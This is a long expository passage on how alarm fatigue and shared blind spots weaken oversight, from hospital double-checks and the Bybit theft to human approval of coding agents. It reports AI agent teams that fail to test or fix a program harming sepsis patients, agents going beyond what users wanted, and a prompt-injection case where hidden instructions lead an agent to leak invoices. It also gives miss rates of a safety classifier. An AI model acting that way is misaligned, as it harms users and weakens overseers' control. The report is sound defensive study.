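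Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second person makes up for relying too much on an automated aid. Forty-eight students working alone and 48 pairs flew simulated flights. The pilot followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its danger zone or the plane passed a marker on a map. The aid announced these events, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

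On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either. If two people had missed events independently at that rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. But the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so the experiment did not test a dedicated checker.

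The pair also shared an aid that could mislead them both. In a separate experiment, students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of six events that the aid did not announce, while students with it missed 2.44. Explaining to students how people over-rely on automation reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect.

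The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about security guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could make the sites less secure, partly because guards who can count on colleagues may do less themselves. In his model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points.

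Bunn replied that the result depends on how quickly effort falls. He tried versions in which each new guard instead reduces the others' remaining effectiveness by 15% or 5%. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

| Guards | Each addition removes 15 points | Each addition removes 15% | Each addition removes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
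| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps in all three versions, but whether a sixth helps depends on the version. Bunn found the first version implausible because many sites employ large guard forces, but he noted that no public data show how strong the effect is. He suggested measuring it in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already hold.

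Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument and found that loafing mainly made extra guards inefficient. The system backfired because of common-mode error, in which a single fault, such as a guard who secretly works for the attackers, defeats several safeguards at once. Loafing made that effect worse. A misleading summary could similarly cause several approvers to fail at once.

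### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals have tested shared review in practice for decades. Halligan and colleagues examined policies from 82 English hospital trusts and found that all required two people to check at least some controlled drugs. In 64 trusts, the rule covered every medicine given to a child. The researchers suggest that the lists of medicines needing two checkers may have grown as hospitals added a medicine after each local error, much as engineers add alarms after accidents.

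In an independent check, the second nurse works from the prescription without first hearing the other nurse's answer. The check is primed if the first nurse reveals the answer beforehand. A medication safety officer who responded to Halligan and colleagues' survey contrasted asking "can you check this morphine?" with asking "what is this?" Of the 82 policies, 52 called for independent checks, but only 21 explained how to do one or why independence matters.

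Nurses rarely check independently in practice. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses checked 36 of these (1%) independently and did a primed check for 92.5%.

Where the rules required a double check, doses that got one did not have significantly fewer errors than doses that got an incomplete check or none. Few doses went without a check, so the result is compatible with a wide range of effects, from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. When nurses double-checked without having to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have chosen the doses where a second check would help most, or the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful anyway. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average,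 which Halligan and colleagues say adds up to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

Interviews help explain why the second check often adds little. *Double checking medicines* (2008) drew on 991 error reports and 40 interviews at a hospital in northern England. Staff there described deferring to senior colleagues, feeling less responsible, checking automatically and lacking time. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls the two-nurse check "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that nurses also skip checks because they are interrupted, have heavy workloads or can't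 find a free colleague.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two checkers are better than one. Only three of the studies were of good quality, and one of those found fewer errors with double-checking. However, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses identified more errors than single nurses in a simulation.

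What the second person looks for also matters. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes another simulation, in which second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with one checklist and 80% with a checklist that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. The prompt specified exactly what to compare, which may be why it worked when Skitka's general instruction to "Verify" did not.

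### The missing evidence on tired groups

None of these studies followed a group of approvers through a long run of requests to measure how many more bad ones they approved as they tired. The fall from 87.5% to 49% is therefore a calculation that assumes a loss of attention. The closest result, from a study cited by ECRI, suggests no such loss, since independent double checks caught 95% of errors regardless of workload or time on shift. But the people in that study did check independently, unlike almost all of the nurses in the children's hospital.

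An organisation could collect the missing evidence by adding known bad requests to the queue at random times and recording each approver's decision separately. This would show whether approvers tire and whether they tend to miss the same requests. People who share a queue may well tire at the same time, in which case the members of a quorum would be least able to catch each other's mistakes when they were most likely to make them.

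### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though at least three authorised people had to sign the transaction. The money was in a cold wallet, which Bybit kept offline for safety. To move it, the signers used a web page run by another company, Safe.

The attackers tampered with that page. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer but approved a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet, according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. Investigators at the security firm Sygnia found that the attackers had apparently tampered with the page by taking over a Safe developer's computer and planting code designed to target Bybit's signers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

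Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. In his account, summarised in CertiK's *Bybit incident technical analysis*, all the signers saw the same false display, which was at Safe's real web address and showed the expected destination. The transaction then went to a Ledger, a small device with its own screen that holds the signing key, and Zhou said he signed without verifying it there. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit crypto theft* said the signers as a group had not checked the full details on the device. Such devices often show a complex transaction as code, so a signer who looked might still not have understood it.

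The Bybit theft is an example of a shared display failing, not of reviewer fatigue. Several people signed the transaction, but they all relied on the same source of information. Another signer looking at the same page would have added almost nothing, while one person with a separate, readable display of what the transaction would do could have stopped the theft. Because the transfer seemed routine, habit may have made the signers less inclined to check, but that isn't evidence that a stream of requests had worn them down.

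### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

A group that doesn't get tired can also leave a problem that no member takes responsibility for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between missing more cases and spending more.

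In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With three of the models, the teams' programs caught 59, 36 and 35 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. With the other two, the gap was about 5 points or less.

The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, or to try to fix the harm once they had found it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. The explanation fitted less well on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap on only one model.

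Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better on most models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

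Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and the agents were building software rather than reviewing alarms, so human approvers might respond differently. A safety lead also brings back some of the dependence on one reviewer that a quorum is meant to avoid. Each lead in the experiment had only one project to look after, but an organisation that gave one person the final say over hundreds of requests a day could overload that person.

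## Ways to reduce alarms and how they go wrong

Extra reviewers add little if they are tired or all rely on the same misleading display, so many organisations try to reduce the number of alarms reviewers receive. Some change the monitor to raise fewer alarms, and others use rules and software to hide, merge or rank the alarms in the queue. Every method risks removing a real warning along with the worthless ones.

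### Deciding which alarms should exist

In industry, rationalisation means reviewing a plant's alarms one by one. For each alarm, the team records the likely cause, the action the operator should take, the time available and the consequence of doing nothing. The team removes alarms that need no action or turns them into log entries, and prioritises the rest by consequence and time available. The work is slow, since reviewing 5,000 alarms at five minutes each takes more than 400 hours.

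A quicker approach is to start with the few alarms that sound most often. Snelgar (2015), in *Implementing Industry Best Practice Alarm Management*, did this at a large coal-fired power station that had never managed its alarms. Snelgar used six months of records to find the worst alarms, including a level alarm on a hopper and an acidity alarm in a water plant, and calculated that fixing them could cut the alarm rate by 40%. Guy (2016), in *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, estimated from two companies' records that suppressing selected alarms could cut rates by 30%. Both figures are projections, not measurements taken after a change.

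Hospitals have measured larger reductions. In 2014, Boston Medical Center reported cutting the audible heart-monitor alarms on one ward from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. Staff had widened the default heart rate limits and silenced low-level warnings that needed no response. The hospital reported no harm from missed heart problems, but a trial on a single ward could easily miss a rare harm.

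### Deadbands and delay timers

Some alarms are worth keeping but sound too often. Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm at 80%, and the surface is rippling. Twelve readings taken ten seconds apart alternate between just below the limit (79.6 to 79.9) and just above it (80.1 to 80.4). The level has hardly changed, but it rises past the limit six times and sets off the alarm each time.

A deadband is a gap between the level that starts an alarm and the level that clears it. A delay timer holds the alarm until the reading has stayed beyond the limit for a set time.

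| Setting | Alarms in two minutes |
|---|---|
| Starts above 80%, clears below 80% | 6 |
| Deadband: starts above 80%, clears below 78% | 1 |
| Delay: starts after 30 seconds above 80% | 0 |

The deadband can hide a second problem, although it doesn't delay the first alarm. If the operator lowers the level to 79% and it starts climbing again, no new alarm sounds because the first one never cleared.

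The delay postpones every alarm, including the first. If the tank is filling by one percentage point a minute, the level will be only 80.5% when the alarm sounds. If it is filling by one point a second, the tank will overflow ten seconds before the alarm. A delay therefore has to be much shorter than the time the problem takes to do harm.

That is harder to arrange in a hospital. In the San Francisco intensive care units described earlier, a 30-second delay would have prevented 156 of the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but the other 12, which were for life-threatening episodes, would have reached staff half a minute later.

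### Alarms that depend on the plant's state

Deadbands and delays do little about a flood in which many different alarms each sound once. Engineers can reduce these floods by giving equipment different alarm limits for different states, such as running, starting up or shut down. In the earlier example, a failed pump set off eight alarms. Software that recognised the heater's automatic shutdown could suppress the three alarms that the shutdown caused, leaving five.

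State-based alarms also help when a plant restarts. An alarm that is already on cannot sound again, so until the old alarms clear, operators may be starting the plant without useful warnings. The vendor's article in Digital Refining repeats a common estimate that 70% of plant incidents happen during start-up or shutdown, but gives no source.

State-based suppression depends on identifying the state correctly. If software treats a shutdown command as proof that a heater is off, it will hide the heater's alarms even when the heater is still burning. The operators at Three Mile Island made the same kind of mistake when they took a command to close a valve as proof that it had closed. Software that also checks the measured fuel flow is less likely to make this mistake. Even with good rationalisation and state-based suppression, exida warns, some floods may remain.

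### Shelving, grouping and ranking

Operators can shelve an alarm they already understand, such as one from a sensor under repair. A shelved alarm without an expiry time is easy to forget. Shelving is safest when it expires automatically and the display lists every shelved alarm, so the next shift knows which warnings it won't receive.

Grouping replaces many related alarms with one entry. For control rooms, exida recommends an overview that groups alarms by plant area and a timeline that shows them beside the operator's actions. The order of events on the timeline offers clues to the cause.

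Security teams can group alerts automatically. *CT0* (2026), a paper about an AI model for security work, describes a test with 1,588,769 alerts from six simulated or recorded environments. Merging alerts that shared a computer, a signature and a five-minute window left 47,064 groups, about one for every 34 alerts. Because this method groups alerts by similarity, an attack that triggers several kinds of alert still appears as several groups. It can also put an attack and routine activity in the same group, so an analyst who dismisses the group dismisses both.

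Ranking decides which groups of alerts people see first. The researchers assumed that analysts could review 25% of the groups each hour, and measured how many of the 1,621 attack-related groups fell within that limit. Ranking groups by the number of alerts they contained kept 42.4% of the attack-related groups. The AI model's ranking kept only 6.0%, while a random choice would have kept roughly 25%. The model had little information, since it received only each alert's signature and a rough count.

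Even the better ranking missed more than half of the attack groups. Ranking by count also places noisy attacks, such as scans that try hundreds of web addresses, above a single login by an intruder with a stolen password. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing a ranking on alerts that arrived after those used to train it, setting the budget to match analysts' actual capacity, and comparing the results with a simple ranking by severity.

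### Two filters in series

Another approach is to pass every alarm to a second monitor and show people only those that both monitors flag. Suppose the monitor in the million-event example feeds a second one that also detects 90% of harmful events and flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent:

real alarms left = 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1

false alarms left = 999,990 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 100

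The second filter removes 9,900 false alarms and about one real one. Precision rises from 0.09% to about 7.5%, and the team of 20, which can review 1,600 alarms a day, can examine every remaining alarm.

The benefit disappears if the monitors make the same mistakes. The table also shows the opposite arrangement, where the second monitor is a backup and either can raise an alarm.

| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms |
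|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 10,000 |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 8.1 | 100 |
| Both must flag, identical errors | 9 | 10,000 |
| Either can flag, independent errors | 9.9 | 19,900 |
| Either can flag, identical errors | 9 | 10,000 |

When both monitors must flag an event to raise an alarm, shared false alarms cause the harm. Shared misses do no extra harm, because an event that the first monitor misses raises no alarm whatever the second one does. When the second monitor is a backup, shared misses cause the harm, since it exists to catch what the first one missed.

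The two filters are unlikely to be fully independent. The second receives only events that the first flagged as suspicious, so it will probably flag more than 1% of the harmless ones. If it flags 20% of them, 2,000 false alarms remain, more than the team can review.

Human review also filters out some real alarms along with the false ones. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that acts on any alarm nobody has reviewed, with analysts who recognise 90% of the real alarms they review. When analysts review all alarms instead of 12% of them, the share of harmless events the system acts on falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks it acts on also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The system misses more attacks because analysts dismiss some that the detector flagged.

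### AI triage of security alerts

Security companies now sell language models as this second filter. The model investigates each alert by searching the organisation's records, then dismisses it or escalates it to a person. The best recent tests report both kinds of error, but they use replayed attacks rather than alerts from a working SOC.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common ways of organising such an investigation. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, through a real alert system and sampled 1,247 alerts. Labels in the recording showed which events belonged to the attack, and 225 of the sampled alerts matched one of those events. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, could not see the labels.

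Every method missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The simplest, in which the model ran up to three searches and then decided, did best. Asking the model to review its own verdict made the results worse. One self-review method corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones. The models also tended to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something.

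All five methods missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared only about 9. Running the same model in five different ways therefore gives much less protection than five independent checks.

The researchers then designed a system called AIDA, which missed only 7 of the 225. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. Dismissing an alert requires either positive evidence that it is harmless or a thorough search. AIDA cost about 11 cents an alert.

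Most of the improvement seems to come from how the first agent investigates. In a smaller test, that agent alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. Adding the other two agents reduced the harmless alerts escalated from 5 to 1. *CORTEX* (2025) similarly reports fewer false positives when several specialised agents investigate together than when one works alone.

Amazon Web Services tested its own triage agent on 794 cases, described in *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026). The company based the cases on 129 patterns from real incidents, which it used software to re-enact in test cloud accounts. The testers knew the correct answer to each case because they had carried out the attack or the harmless activity themselves. One security engineer labelled each case, a second reviewed it, and they discussed the roughly 8% on which they disagreed.

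The table below gives both kinds of error. Its last column applies each system's error rates to the million-event monitor's 10,009 daily alarms. It assumes the team of 20 reviews up to 1,600 of the escalated alarms, chosen at random, and judges them all correctly.

| System | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Harmful events the team would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI triage | – | – | 1.4 |
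| Simplest method | 91 of 225 (40%) | 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) | 5.4 |
| AIDA | 7 of 225 (3%) | 12 of 1,022 (1.2%) | 8.7 |
| Amazon's agent | 14 of 475 (3%) | 85 of 319 (27%) | 5.2 |

The two tests used different alerts, so the table can't show which system is better. It does show that a filter missing 40% of attacks can help an overloaded team as much as one missing 3%, if the second still escalates more alarms than the team can read.

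These error rates may not hold in a real SOC. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in AIDA's test and 60% of Amazon's cases, while successful attacks made up about 0.01% of alerts at the US supercomputing centre. AIDA was also tested mostly on two kinds of noisy web scan, which accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. It missed 4 of the other 5, including one of the two that showed the attacker gaining greater control of a computer. Five alerts are too few for a firm conclusion, but misses matter most at these stages of an attack. In a second, more varied recorded attack, AIDA missed 1 of 20 attack alerts.

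The tests also don't show whether AI does better than people, because no analysts worked through the same 794 cases. Begimher and colleagues estimate from Amazon's general records that experienced analysts typically detect 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly reject 70% to 80% of harmless alerts.

### Korean Air 801

Suppressing alarms is most dangerous when the suppression is broad and nobody has to renew it. On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam at night descended too early and hit a hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had switched off almost all of the area's system for warning air traffic controllers about low aircraft.

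According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the warning system originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. The FAA then installed software that blocked warnings within 54 miles, leaving only a one-mile-wide ring at the outer edge, farthest from the airport and less than 4% of the original area. FAA staff said the change was a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings, but the agency could not explain the specific reasons for it.

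The temporary change lasted two and a half years. It took effect in February 1995, and FAA evaluators noted it that July as information that required no follow-up. New software in April 1996 kept the same block. Another evaluation in April 1997 didn't mention it.

The FAA adjusted the system's settings to reduce false warnings and restored it 17 days after the crash. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. That is a burden, but it suggests the FAA could have made the system tolerable without blocking it.

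The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) attributes the crash mainly to the captain's poorly planned approach and the other crew members' failure to challenge it. It lists the FAA's decision to block the warnings as a contributing factor. The approach controller had also stopped watching the flight when he was supposed to continue, and he missed a warning that a second, less precise system displayed about six seconds before impact.

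An earlier warning might still have helped. The second system only changed the display, but the blocked system also had a sound, which could have drawn the controller's attention back to the flight. The NTSB calculated that if the crew had begun to climb 12 seconds before impact, the plane would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. The controller would have had to pass on the warning before then, and the crew would have had to act on it. The crew had already failed to act on several automatic height calls in the cockpit.

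### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas escaping from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 people. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told investigators that the crew kept part of the alarm system "inhibited", meaning that a gas detector still reported to a control panel but did not sound an alarm across the rig. In the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), he says managers "did not want people to wake up at 3 a.m." because of false alarms. He had discovered the practice about a year earlier and last complained about it three days before the explosion.

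The rig's owner, Transocean, disputed the importance of this. It produced statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. Both accounts can be true if the crew had inhibited only some of the detectors.

Gas alarms did reach the bridge that night. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that nobody there used the emergency system to shut down the engines, a possible ignition source for the gas. The detectors were not set to shut the engines down automatically, and the bridge crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do it manually. The crew also did not sound the general alarm after two detectors activated, although the rig's procedures required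 it.

Inhibiting the alarms therefore made the whole rig depend on a few people at one panel. Shutting down the engines immediately might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. It is less clear that a general alarm would have saved the 11 people who died, because they were all last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, close to the first explosion. The inhibited alarms had nothing to do with the failure of the well, which had already happened by then.

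The crew had a real problem, since people who lose sleep to false alarms are more likely to make mistakes and to ignore the next alarm. But they could have kept more protection by repairing or adjusting the worst detectors, or by silencing those detectors' alarms only in the sleeping quarters and for a limited time.

### Measuring what a monitor misses

Anyone who suppresses alarms needs to know whether real ones are disappearing. The obvious method is to examine a random sample of the events that the monitor did not flag. If a share *p* of them are harmful, then:

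chance that *n* randomly chosen events include no harmful ones = (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If the team of 20 spends a whole day examining 1,600 unflagged events and finds nothing harmful, it can say with 95% confidence only that less than about 0.19% of unflagged events are harmful. If the rate were 0.19%, the team would still have about a 5% chance of finding no harmful events.

In the million-event example, 0.19% is about 1,900 events a day, but only 10 events a day are harmful and the monitor misses one of them. The team could not use the sample to tell this monitor from one that misses all 10. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 unflagged events are harmful, the team would have to examine about 300,000 of them and find no harmful ones, which would take more than six months of full-time work.

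Random samples work better where misses are more common. AIDA dismissed 1,017 alerts, 7 of them wrongly. Checking 300 of those dismissals at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake. Organisations can also concentrate their checks on events that scored just below the monitor's threshold, where misses are likely to be more common, but this won't reveal an attack that the monitor scored as completely ordinary.

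Planted test cases are a far more efficient way to measure how often rare events are detected. Software used in airport baggage screening occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it. If an organisation plants 100 harmful events and its monitor flags 90, the detection rate for events of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%, no matter how rare real attacks are.

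Planted cases can test the reviewers as well as the monitor. A team can trace each case through the queue to see whether the monitor missed it, a suppression rule hid it, nobody opened it, or someone opened it and dismissed it. At Guam, a simulated low approach could have revealed the blocked warnings long before the crash. People tend to miss targets that rarely appear, and planted cases may reduce this tendency by making realistic targets more common.

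The result depends on the quality of the test cases. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, and each one takes time to review. Begimher and colleagues had a language model write variations on real incidents, and their engineers still rejected about 15% because they were unrealistic or lacked enough evidence to investigate. Testers can plant only attacks they have thought of, so a monitor that catches 90% of planted cases may catch a much smaller share of new kinds of attack.

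## People approving the actions of AI agents

Planted test cases can also measure how well people supervise AI agents. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people approving a coding agent's actions stopped only about one in seven of the planted dangerous commands.

A coding agent carries out software tasks by using tools. To fix a bug, for example, it may read files, edit code, install a package and run tests. Many agents pause and show a permission prompt before a step that could do harm. The person can usually approve the action once, approve all similar actions from then on, or refuse.

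A permission prompt is an alarm that pauses the agent's work until someone answers it. Unlike a nurse, who can do something else while ignoring a monitor, a developer who ignores a prompt leaves the agent idle. Approving without checking is the quickest way to clear the prompt, but it can let a harmful action through. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer complains of losing the speed that agents offer "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

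### What the prompt shows

Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even a short command can be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports about agents and files in that study, 105 involved a weakness in user review. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 of them, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. A few had both problems.

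A readable approval prompt can still mislead if the danger comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

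They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
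| The same facts, with their combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People may do worse at work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The better prompts, which spell out the consequence, also took about twice as long to answer as the short ones. A developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes answering them instead of 27. An organisation that wants people to read better prompts will probably have to send fewer prompts.

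### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. About 62% of users have also, at some point, turned permission checks off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

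A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of inattention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random will approve 97% and stop only 3% of the dangerous ones. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, Anthropic would need to know which requests they refused.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of its permission prompts. They are willing to refuse the agent, so deference alone doesn't explain why they approve most prompts. However, a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to run the tests does. A developer might reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library or solves the wrong problem. The gap may therefore reflect how often each kind of proposal needs changing as well as how closely people read it.

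### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that it was a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. It then gave the same commands to an automated classifier, a program that decides whether to allow or block each action.

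The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a backup to the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

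Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce this pattern, and the decline is much steeper than the one among Mackworth's volunteers on their two-hour watch. But it could also have occurred because the testers who got through more than 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random.

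Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures. If all the testers had blocked 17% of the commands, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, which accounts for only 36 of the 910 misses. Turan's simulated reviewer began with perfect reliability, but these testers missed five commands out of six while they were still fresh. Some may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have thought that nothing important was at risk.

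The artificial setting makes it hard to say how developers would do on their own computers. People might take more care with their own files than with a test environment. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have encouraged care, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like reasonable steps towards the goal. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the test can't show whether a few people catch most of them or everyone catches a few.

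Another limit of the comparison with the classifier is that it covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, a week before making it the default for many customers. These limits don't make 13.6% look like effective supervision, but the exact figure may not apply outside the test.

### The classifier that replaced most prompts

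Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans have started in "auto mode", which uses this kind of classifier instead of asking the user about each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check.
2. For riskier actions, such as shell commands, a language model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
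3. If it flags the action, the model looks again and reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If the model still objects, Claude Code blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, so that it can look for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the person gets control back.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision.

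When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published error rates for the quick check alone and for both checks together. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases missed | Artificial leaks missed |
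|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The two checks filter actions in series. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the full classifier would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so about 17% of the blocked actions would be dangerous. If a person were prompted to approve all 10,000, 0.1% of the prompts would involve a dangerous action.

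The 17% miss rate comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

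Anthropic has since given the classifier stricter rules about where data may go. It now refuses some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks for them. It also checks for unsaved work before allowing a command that could destroy it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These were artificial attacks, so the result doesn't replace the 17% figure for real cases.

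Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. A model, rather than a person, judged the harm.

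The rule that returns control to the person should produce rare and fairly informative alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to get 20 false blocks, unless it kept retrying the same blocked action. Repeated blocks therefore suggest either a real problem or a setting that doesn't suit the work. But the person who takes over may not have been following the agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this with an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

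### How developers oversee agents

Developers' accounts of their own habits are more flattering than the results of Anthropic's test. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer they interviewed had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

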